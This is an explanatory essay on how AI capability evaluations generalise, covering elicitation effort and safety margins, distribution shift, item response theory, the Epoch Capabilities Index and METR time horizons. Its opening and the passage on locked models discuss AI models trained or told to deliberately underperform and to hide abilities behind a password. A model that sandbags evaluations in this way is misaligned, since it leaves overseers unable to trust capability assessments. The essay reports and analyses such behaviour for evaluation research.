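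Both this measure and Le and colleagues' edit also require examples of the model performing at full ability. Two to five pairs of good and bad answers were enough for the edit, but a direction taken from models told to underperform recovered about 0% of the lost performance in models trained to underperform. An auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it is underperforming or, if it is, which kind of underperformance to look for. Internal evidence can therefore support a claim that a model has an ability much better than a claim that it lacks one.

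### Effort and margins in safety rules

Safety rules need to specify how hard evaluators must look for a dangerous ability before reporting that a model lacks it. The safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, evaluators should adapt the token budget, tools and prompts, fine-tune the model, and match the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 likewise aims to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could extract. It calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds.

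Nobody can establish the best performance that anyone could get from a model. Under these rules, evaluators instead try to match what a particular attacker could get with a particular budget, which is still hard.

A safety margin covers some of the capability that testing misses. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, expressed its margin in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms. Its warning tests were meant to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the dangerous level. The 2024 version also required a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The European code calls for margins that allow for under-elicitation and later improvements, but it gives no number.

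AISI's cyber results show how large a margin might have to be. Suppose a developer sets its limit at a time horizon of 8 hours and adds a margin by stopping at 4. A model with a measured horizon of 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens passes. At 50 million tokens, the same model's measured horizon could be 14 hours, nearly twice the limit. A sevenfold difference from the token budget alone would use up most margins, although the developer could have avoided this particular error by paying for longer runs.

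The objection to all such rules is that failed attempts to raise a lower bound, however many, don't show that it is close to the true maximum. Some researchers hope that fine-tuning and activation edits can provide an upper bound, because a method that alters the model should bring out at least as much as any prompt can. Le and colleagues describe such methods as giving upper-bound estimates. Their own circuit-broken model is a counterexample, since fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of the hidden gap, while a password of only a few characters in the prompt recovered nearly all of it.

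Experiments with locked models, which hide abilities they have, provide some evidence of how much a set of methods misses. If the methods recover nearly everything from many models that hide abilities in different ways, they are less likely to miss much in the next one. But this assumes that the next model resembles those in the experiments, and researchers have built their test models in only a few ways. Attackers also have more time than testers. A team with four weeks before a release can match the tools attackers have that month, but once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep looking for a better set-up for years.

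## From the tasks in the test to the tasks in use

A company that buys a coding agent cares more about how often it will finish the company's own requests than about the best score anyone could get from it. Even if the company tests the agent in the set-up it will use, under a scoring rule it accepts, the score can mislead because the benchmark's tasks differ from the company's. Researchers call a difference between the tasks or inputs in a test and those in use a distribution shift. The term covers both new kinds of task and familiar kinds in new proportions.

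If only the proportions differ, the company can correct for them by keeping the test's success rate s(t) on each kind of task and using its own shares p(t) in the average:

deployed success = Σ p(t) × s(t).

Statisticians call this reweighting. The same calculation converted the payment system's failure rate at one shop into its rate at another, with p(t) taken from an operational profile. A hypothetical agent shows how much the mix of tasks can matter.

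| Kind of task | Success rate | Share of the test | Share of the company's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 25% | 40% |
| Long | 20% | 5% | 40% |

The agent averages 0.70 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 79% on the test's mix of tasks. It averages 0.20 × 90 + 0.40 × 60 + 0.40 × 20 = 50% on the company's mix. Its score on each kind of task is the same in both places, so the whole 29-point drop comes from the change in mix.

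The corrected figure is less precise than the original. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, only five are long, and the 20% success rate on them comes from a single success. That rate has a standard error of 18 points. The company's mix raises its weight from 0.05 to 0.4, which raises the standard error of the overall average from 3.6 points to 8.2. The forecast is therefore 50%, give or take 16 points (two standard errors). A tester who knew the company's mix in advance could draw the 100 tasks in those proportions and halve the margin to about 8 points.

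### Kinds of task that the test lacks

Now suppose a fifth of the company's requests are database migrations, and the benchmark has none. The shares are 20% short, 30% medium, 30% long and 20% migrations. The tested kinds contribute 0.20 × 90 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.30 × 20 = 42 points. The migrations contribute between 0 points, if the agent fails them all, and 20 points, if it completes them all. We can therefore conclude only that deployed success lies between 42% and 62%. More runs of the benchmark would not narrow that range, because none would include a migration.

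A company that wants one number has to add an assumption. Leaving out the migrations and averaging over the rest gives 42 / 0.8 = 52.5%, which assumes that the agent does as well on migrations as on everything else. Assuming only that migrations are no easier than medium tasks lowers the top of the range to 54%. A small test on migrations is more useful than either assumption. If the agent completes 10 of 25 trial migrations, the forecast becomes 42 + 0.2 × 40 = 50%, with a margin of error of only about 4 points due to chance in those 25 runs.

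The company may not know which kinds of tasks are missing from the test. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the term "user entropy" for the varied and unpredictable ways in which people word requests, interpret outputs and put a tool to new uses. They object that benchmarks remove this variation as noise, even though it can determine whether a deployment succeeds. Their white paper offers more argument than measurement, and it also promotes a testing forum they are building. But reweighting does face this problem, because the shares p(t) come from past requests and people may change what they ask for once they have the agent. For example, engineers who find that it handles small fixes well may start sending it larger ones.

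### Which differences need measuring

Reweighting also assumes that the agent succeeds equally often on each kind of task in the test and in use. This can be false even when both use the same categories, because sorting tasks by length doesn't separate well-documented code from poorly documented code. Suppose the agent completes 64% of medium tasks in well-documented code and 24% in poorly documented code. In the benchmark, 90% of medium tasks involve well-documented code, so the average is 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 24 = 60%. In the company's older code, only 30% do, so the average is 0.3 × 64 + 0.7 × 24 = 36%. Medium tasks make up 40% of the work in the first example, so this difference alone would lower the 50% forecast to about 40%.

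Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a causal effect found in one population holds in another, a property they call transportability. Suppose researchers run a drug trial in Los Angeles, measure the effect in each age group, and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can average the age-specific effects, weighting each by that age group's share of New York's population. This is the reweighting formula with age groups in place of kinds of task.

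Suppose the researchers had recorded language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't change how people respond to the drug, but it is correlated with age, which does. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that choosing the right formula requires knowledge of causes as well as statistics.

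The length of a coding task can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the company's engineers work slowly in an unfamiliar programming tool, and its records show long times for jobs that the benchmark's engineers would have finished quickly. The jobs are no harder for the agent, so reweighting by recorded length would make the forecast too low, whereas ignoring the documentation makes it too high.

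Pearl and Bareinboim write such knowledge down in a selection diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Wherever a mechanism might differ between the two populations, they add a square that points to the variable it affects. Leaving out a square assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. A diagram for the agent might have a square pointing to documentation but none pointing directly to success, which assumes that the agent does equally well on tasks with the same length and documentation wherever they come from. According to *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting*, reweighting works when the measured variables block every path from a square to the outcome, so here the tester has to measure length and documentation together. If the company also uses a private programming language that no benchmark includes, a path stays open, and the tester needs new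 test runs because reweighting won't work. For more complicated diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) addresses how to decide whether two populations share enough for a result to transfer.

Reweighting rests on two assumptions, which epidemiologists call positivity and exchangeability. Positivity means that every kind of case in the target population also occurs in the study, which fails for the database migrations. Exchangeability means that cases with the same measured variables respond the same way in the study and in the target population, which fails when nobody records the documentation. Both recur among the assumptions that the scoping review *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations* collects from published studies.

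The method is only as reliable as the diagram, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that drawing one takes more knowledge than describing a single population. Hardly anyone has that knowledge for coding agents, since nobody has a full list of the task features that affect success. A diagram is still better than a general warning that results may not generalise, because its author has to make a claim that someone can check. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

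### What unlabelled data cannot show

Checking such a claim usually requires labelled data, meaning inputs for which someone has supplied the right answer. Companies have far more unlabelled data, such as years of unsorted customer messages, so being able to estimate a system's accuracy from unlabelled data would be convenient.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is impossible in general to estimate a system's accuracy in use, even with unlimited labelled data from the test and unlimited unlabelled data from use. Accuracy depends on how the right answers relate to the inputs, and that relation can change while the inputs look the same. An estimate is possible only under assumptions about the shift from test to use that are strong enough to determine the new relation.

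Suppose a program sorts support tickets into bug reports and questions, and calls a ticket a bug report whenever it contains an error message. We have 100 old tickets with their true labels.

| | With error message | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | 45 | 5 |
| Questions | 15 | 35 |

The program is right on 80 of the 100 tickets (45 + 35). Nobody has labelled this year's tickets, and 78% of them contain an error message, up from 60%.

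One possible assumption is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. A ticket with an error message is then still a bug report 75% of the time, and one without is still a question 87.5% of the time. The program's accuracy is then 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 87.5%, or about 78%.

Another is label shift, in which the share of bug reports changes but each kind of ticket looks the same as before. Error messages still appear in 90% of bug reports and 30% of questions, so they can appear in 78% of all tickets only if 80% of tickets are now bug reports. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

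Both accounts fit the unlabelled tickets exactly, but accuracy falls by 2 points in one and rises by 6 in the other. Without either assumption, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. Garg and colleagues prove from a similar example that no single method can be right under both kinds of shift.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method, based on the model's confidence in each answer, that often works. If the model is right on 80% of the old data, the tester finds the confidence level that 80% of the old answers exceed, then counts how many new answers exceed it. If 65% do, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 65%. Across several collections of images and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method relies on confidence meaning roughly the same thing on new data as on old, and they say that it must fail on some shifts. According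 to *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), one other method needs the user to say roughly which features have shifted, another needs the proportions of the labels in advance, and a third needs access to the inside of the model.

Labelling a random sample of current tickets avoids all of these assumptions. Sorting 400 of them by hand would measure the program's accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, no matter how the tickets had changed.

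### Accuracy on the line

For a few years, experiments suggested that distribution shift might be more orderly than the theory allowed. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mainly image classifiers. They tested each on data like its training data and on data from somewhere else. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but by an amount that they could predict. When they plotted new accuracy against old, the models lay close to a line:

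Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. With invented values of a = −0.5 and b = 1, a model that scores 90% on the old data scores 78% on the new data, and one that scores 97.5% on the old data scores 93% on the new.

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and other researchers had collected a fresh version of it by the same procedure. Among 1,060 models, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the fresh photographs. A different design, a longer training run or a smaller training set moved a model along the line but not off it.

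This is the closest thing in AI testing to the solar panel's formula. If a line held, a company could test ten agents on its own labelled tasks and then predict an eleventh agent's result on those tasks from its public score. The company would have to test the first ten itself because the line is different for each pair of datasets.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In the Camelyon17 dataset, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on images from a hospital they had not seen. On wildlife camera photographs, models first trained on a large general collection of images followed one line, while models without that training followed a different line much less closely.

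Worse still, the models that do best on old data may do worst on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) explains how this could happen. Suppose the training photographs show one kind of object mostly against grass and another mostly against sand, and the new photographs have the backgrounds swapped. A model that relies more on the background will do better on the old photographs and worse on the new ones.

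Teney and colleagues found this pattern in the hospital images. They took ten networks that other researchers had trained and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, more passes brought slightly higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lower accuracy on the new one. A method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features made the trade-off much clearer. When they kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the trade-off was no longer visible. They think earlier studies missed it because those studies compared too narrow a selection of models. Inverse patterns also appeared, to different extents, in four of the five other datasets they tried.

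Later work found more exceptions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors in the training labels, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to turn the relationship negative. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a curve instead of a line when models had learned a misleading association. It also tested a popular way to find the line without labels, by measuring how often pairs of models agree on the new data. Agreement matched accuracy closely without a misleading association but was too high with one, probably because models that have learned the same wrong cue give the same wrong answer.

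Most of these experiments used classifiers trained on a single dataset, so they don't show what a language model trained on much of the internet would do. They matter to a buyer because systems that score similarly on old tasks may score differently on new ones. The four models that scored about the same on DeepSWE but very differently on the practising engineers' change requests look similar to the hospital case, although those two benchmarks differed in more than their tasks. A company that tests only the top agent on a public leaderboard could therefore miss one that would do better on its own code.

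### A wider population of tasks, and what finite tests can prove

Testers could also try to generalize from the start by treating the benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population. In February 2026, NIST distinguished benchmark accuracy, which covers the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the larger population. The two need different margins of error. Suppose a model gets 72 of 100 questions right and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 72%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 9 points either way, because it might have done better or worse on another 100 questions from the same source.

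If the model instead has a 72% chance of answering each question correctly, one run leaves both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy uncertain by about 9 points. Because no question is harder than another, a hundred runs reduce both margins to less than 1 point. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. NIST analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A model's lead on a leaderboard can therefore be real for the questions tested without being good evidence that it would also lead on similar questions.

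Generalized accuracy still refers to questions like those in the benchmark. If the benchmark's designers favoured short tasks, the population of questions it represents is also weighted towards short tasks. In the first example, a larger benchmark built in the same way would give a more precise estimate of 79%, but the company got 50%.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask how many tests it takes to support claims about several uses at once. They define a capability relative to a family of tasks, so "can program" has no definite meaning until someone names the family. For average performance, the cost depends on how much the uses overlap with the test. Let q(t) be the share of kind t in the test and compute

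R = Σ p(t)² / q(t).

If the test has the same mix as the use, R is 1. By the bound that Wu and colleagues prove, the number of test tasks needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the largest R among the uses. For the company above,

R = 0.20²/0.70 + 0.40²/0.25 + 0.40²/0.05 ≈ 3.9,

so the benchmark would need almost four times as many tasks as a test built for the company. If some kind of task occurs in use but not in the test, q(t) is zero and R is infinite, which is the case of the database migrations again.

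One test can serve many users if its mix of tasks lies between theirs. Suppose one company's work is 70% short, 25% medium and 5% long tasks, and another's is 20%, 40% and 40%. A test with the average of the two mixes has an R of about 1.3 for both, so roughly 130 shared tasks can replace two separate tests of 100. Adding more companies with overlapping work increases the number of tasks needed only slowly. If the companies' tasks have nothing in common, however, fifty companies need about fifty times as many test tasks as one.

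Claims that a system follows a rule without exception are far harder to support than claims about its average accuracy. There are about 1.1 trillion pairs of whole numbers below 1,048,576. Suppose a model adds all of them correctly except for a cluster of 1,001 pairs at an unknown location. Ten million random tests would have less than a 1% chance of including any of these. The tests would still give a good estimate of the model's average accuracy, which is above 99.9999%, but they can't distinguish the model from one that is always right.

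Wu and colleagues show that even a model as simple as a small circuit can hide such an exception, because it needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies between two limits. An evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs therefore can't rule the exception out with any practical number of tests, even by choosing each test based on earlier results. Knowing the model's structure can help, because some simple functions are either right on every input or wrong on exactly half of them, and twenty random tests would almost certainly expose a wrong one. Wu and colleagues proved this limit on testing for circuits and expect, but have not proved, that it extends to language models. They also assume that the evaluator knows the full family of tasks, which a company with unpredictable users does not.

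### Whether the test and the user mean the same by success

None of these calculations helps if the test counts as a success something the user would reject. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch succeeds if it passes a set of automated tests. The maintainers of a software project also read a patch before merging it, and may reject it for other reasons.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who or what wrote each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflect differences of opinion rather than bad work. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68.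 For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted counts as reaching half the human level.

Acceptance was on average 35 points below the benchmark score before this adjustment and 24 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap. The adjustment may be too small, because reviewers could have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of the projects, and accepted them more readily. That would have raised the human rate and widened the adjusted gap. However, METR favoured the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require.

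Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of these problems differed between models, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code, so the benchmark score rose much more than the acceptance rate. A buyer therefore can't correct every score by halving it, because the right factor depends on the model.

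In METR's study, a 60% score on this benchmark did not mean a 60% chance that a project would accept the patch. METR does not present this gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch, and a better prompt might have fixed many style problems. The study also used one harness, and more recent models might do better.

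Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. This was uncommon in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one. On another benchmark, wrong rejections and wrong acceptances might be closer in number. The two errors would then partly cancel in the average, but the tests would still misjudge many individual patches.

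In an older case from medicine, the developer's measure of success differed from the hospital's. Epic, a company that sells medical records software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5. Wong, Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

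A different share of sepsis patients cannot explain the drop, because the AUC measures how often the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it, regardless of how many patients are in each group. That share does affect how often an alert is correct. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the Michigan stays, and 12% of the alerts were correct. If the model flagged the same fractions of patients with and without sepsis at a hospital where 14% had it, about 24% of its alerts would be correct. Reweighting can account for this difference between hospitals, but not for the lower AUC.

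In an interview with the Verge, Singh suggested that the AUC was lower because Epic had defined sepsis by when doctors billed for treating it, so the model had partly learned to predict what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, but adjusting the alert level trades missed cases against false alarms and doesn't change the AUC. In 2022, according to the medical news site STAT, Epic changed its definition of sepsis to a more widely accepted one and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

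## Separating ability from the difficulty of the test

Exam boards often have to compare pupils who sat different papers. A pupil who scores 70% on a hard paper may be better than one who scores 80% on an easy paper. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, accounts for this by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, and it is the strongest statistical attempt to measure ability independently of the tasks the tester chose.

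The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. A system with ability θ has this chance of success on an item (a question or task) of difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Take system A with ability 1 and system B with ability 0.

| | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
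| System A | 73% | 27% |
| System B | 50% | 12% |
| Gap in percentage points | 23 | 15 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1 | 1 |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal θ − b, the system's ability minus the item's difficulty. Subtracting system B's log-odds from system A's on the same item cancels the difficulty and leaves the difference in ability. Unlike the percentage gap, this difference doesn't depend on which item the tester picked.

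### Rasch's claim and its conditions

*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) defines Rasch's term "specific objectivity" to mean that a comparison between two students should not depend on the questions used, and that a comparison between two questions should not depend on the students who answered them.

Anyone can check the property by counting. Consider only the items on which exactly one of the two systems succeeds. The odds that the successful one is A are

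[P_A × (1 − P_B)] / [P_B × (1 − P_A)] = exp(θ_A − θ_B),

and b has again dropped out. On items of difficulty 0, the systems disagree half the time. On items of difficulty 2, they disagree only 32% of the time. In both cases A wins 73% of the disagreements. If A won 73% of them on easy items and 55% on hard ones, and chance couldn't explain the difference, the Rasch model would be wrong for those systems and items.

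The claim holds only if a single ability governs success on all the items. Once ability is fixed, success on one item must also not make success on another more likely, which rules out ten questions about the same passage. And every item must separate strong from weak systems equally sharply. Many IRT models drop this last condition by giving each item a slope a, so that the log-odds become a(θ − b). A's lead over B then depends on the items again, since it is 2 on an item with slope 2 and 0.5 on one with slope 0.5. In the Rasch model, the number of right answers on a test determines the estimated ability, but with slopes, two systems with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates, as *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out.

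The claim also fails when systems can guess, because a system with no relevant ability still answers a four-option question correctly 25% of the time. With this 25% floor added to the example, A's lead shrinks to 0.87 on the easy item and 0.47 on the hard one.

When test data don't fit the Rasch model, its followers change the test and keep the model. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this approach to language models and requires the data to fit the Rasch model. This makes sense for test designers, who can remove questions that don't fit. But a company that needs a system to handle database migrations can't exclude them from its evaluation just because they don't fit.

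### Items that shift

An item may be easier for one system than the system's ability predicts, for instance because its training data included the answer. Researchers call this differential item functioning when it affects a whole group. To test for it, they use anchor items to put two groups on the same scale, then look for other items that are harder for one group than for equally able members of the other. The general requirement is measurement invariance. According to *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), a test meets it if, at any given level of ability, every group has the same probability of giving each pattern of answers.

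Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran this test on translated benchmarks. They gave about 100 language models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 questions from the academic test MMLU in seven. They used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, they found that particular items became easier or harder in translation. Some of the mathematics problems kept nearly the same difficulty rank in every language, while others went from near the easiest to near the hardest.

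If translation made every item harder by the same amount, the anchors would shift too, so this test could not distinguish that change from an effect of the language as a whole. The models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle translation better.

Rankings were much more stable than individual difficulties. When Dhar and colleagues used a Rasch fit to select half of the mathematics problems, that half ranked new models almost exactly as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. More complicated statistical models, which include slopes and guessing, fitted most of the data better than the Rasch model, so these benchmarks don't strictly meet its conditions. But the estimated slopes agreed poorly between languages, and adding them to the selection rule made the rankings match the full set's less closely. A test can therefore rank models well without giving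 the condition-free comparison that Rasch described.

### One ability or several

Suppose system A has mathematics ability 2 and coding ability 0, while system B has mathematics ability 0 and coding ability 1. On items of difficulty 0, A gets 88% of the mathematics and 50% of the coding right, and B gets 50% and 73%, so which system scores higher overall depends on the mix of items. Fitting a single ability to each system would hide this, but the counting test would reveal it. Among items that only one system gets right, A is the one that is right on 88% in mathematics and only 27% in coding.

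Factor analysis is the usual way to test whether scores reflect more than one ability. It looks for the smallest number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between scores. On general benchmarks, one factor dominates. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which used a more recent sample of frontier models, it accounted for 79.4%.

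A dominant factor in models' scores is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15, because both grow with age, but only weakly correlated among ten-year-olds. Model size and release date may have a similar effect to age, since larger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything. The dominant factor can then separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one and still be a poor guide to the differences between this month's three best models. Truong and Koyejo's textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2026) adds that quite different underlying structures can produce the same responses, so the data alone can't establish that a general ability causes the scores.

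Closer analysis does find separate abilities. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounts for 90% of the variation on five benchmarks, yet scores on code writing and hard general-knowledge questions correlate at only 0.04. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of ability using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted which withheld answers were correct with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general ability alone. Some items stayed correlated after this adjustment, which violates the independence condition.

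Even a single benchmark may mix abilities. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that the science and non-science halves of MMLU don't measure one interchangeable ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) needed three factors to fit the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They interpret these factors as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and sensitivity to harm in context. If these were combined into a single safety score, more frequent refusals could offset untruthful answers.

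### When the harness changes the difficulties

A harness would leave comparisons intact if it added the same amount h to every model's ability on every task. The log-odds would then be θ + h − b, and the odds would be multiplied by exp(h). The failed forecast of GPT-6 Astra's score relied on this assumption when it multiplied Astra's odds by GPT-5.6 Sol's factor.

The approach works better for coding agents. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) gave each model and each harness its own ability score, then used the sum of the two to predict results for model-harness pairs left out of the fit. The AUC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 for a forecast that used only each task's average success rate. A statistical model fitted to all the data, including those pairs, did only slightly better.

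Other studies find that harnesses also change which tasks are hard. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an analysis in which overall differences between agents explained under 3% of the variation in outcomes, while differences in which tasks suited which agent explained 7% to 23%. Hardy and colleagues studied 22 agent benchmarks and estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between harnesses than between models. They also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one where agents try to reproduce research results, though the lower figure could plausibly be as high as 0.58.

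These findings are compatible because tasks differ so much in difficulty that a formula can predict most individual outcomes well while missing the smaller effects that decide a close contest between two models. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding the two numbers may stop working as developers train models alongside specialised harnesses. If every model in the data ran in only one harness, no analysis could separate θ from h. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) makes the same point about its own Rasch fit, in which an agent's estimated ability may include the effect of its harness and a task's estimated difficulty may include the effect of a strict grader.

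### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index describes how it joins 41 benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. It treats a whole benchmark as IRT treats an item, with

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a Bayesian fit estimates all three from the published scores and attaches a margin of uncertainty.

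In an invented example with all slopes equal to 1, model X scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one. The log-odds of these scores are 2 and −1, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. Model Y took only the old benchmark and scored 50%, which puts it 2 units below X. Model Z took only the new one and scored 73%, which puts it 2 units above X. Y and Z share no test, but comparing each with X puts Z 4 units ahead of Y.

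The result depends on X. If X had memorised some of the old benchmark's answers and would otherwise have scored 73%, the new benchmark would be only 2 units harder and Z only 3 units ahead of Y. Using many models as links reduces the effect of such errors, unless the errors are all in the same direction.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI scales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and its *FAQ* compares the scale to chess ratings, which also have no maximum. A model with a single capability rating can score very differently on tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, at about 142, with scores of 78% on a mock high-school mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

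A specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, according to the FAQ. Epoch AI therefore also publishes versions for single fields such as software engineering and mathematics. *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A company buying a coding agent would do better to use the software engineering version, though even that doesn't measure how well the agent works on the company's own code.

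There is little evidence that the index predicts anything outside its own data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, uses the scale to forecast future capabilities and to estimate how fast algorithms improve. Those estimates agree with earlier work, which is a useful check. But the index is a number that its makers define, so a forecast of it is informative about the world only when someone converts it into a score on a test left out of the fit.

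Hardy and colleagues checked a similar scale this way. They fitted model abilities to nine agent benchmarks, adjusting for the harness, and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings on four benchmarks left out of the fit. Rank agreement averaged 0.79 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), compared with 0.46 for a plain average of scores. Three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

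The ECI has no highest value, but it becomes imprecise wherever the benchmarks are too easy or too hard. In the Rasch model, the standard error of an ability estimate from n items of equal difficulty is

1 / √(n × P × (1 − P)).

With 100 items, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.2 logits for a system that gets half of them right, about 0.7 at 98%, and 1.4 at 99.5%. In the comments on *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers compare this to a sensor's limited range of sensitivity. Epoch estimates that single benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so estimates at the top of the scale always depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard for the best models.

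### METR's time horizon

In the ECI, difficulty comes from the same scores as capability. METR instead takes difficulty from outside the AI results, by measuring how long each task takes a skilled human. It then fits a curve for each system:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time, h the system's time horizon and k the steepness of the curve. At t = h the chance of success is 50%.

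Suppose a system has a horizon of 4 hours and k = 0.6. It completes 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 48 minutes. Someone who relies on the system without checking its work needs the 80% horizon.

Each system's curve has its own steepness, so two curves can cross. A second system with a horizon of 3 hours and k = 1.2 completes 87% of one-hour tasks, more than the first, but only 5% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is shorter than the first system's, but its 80% horizon of 81 minutes is longer. Which system ranks higher therefore depends on the tasks used, which the Rasch model rules out. Ranking the systems by their 50% horizons alone would hide this dependence.

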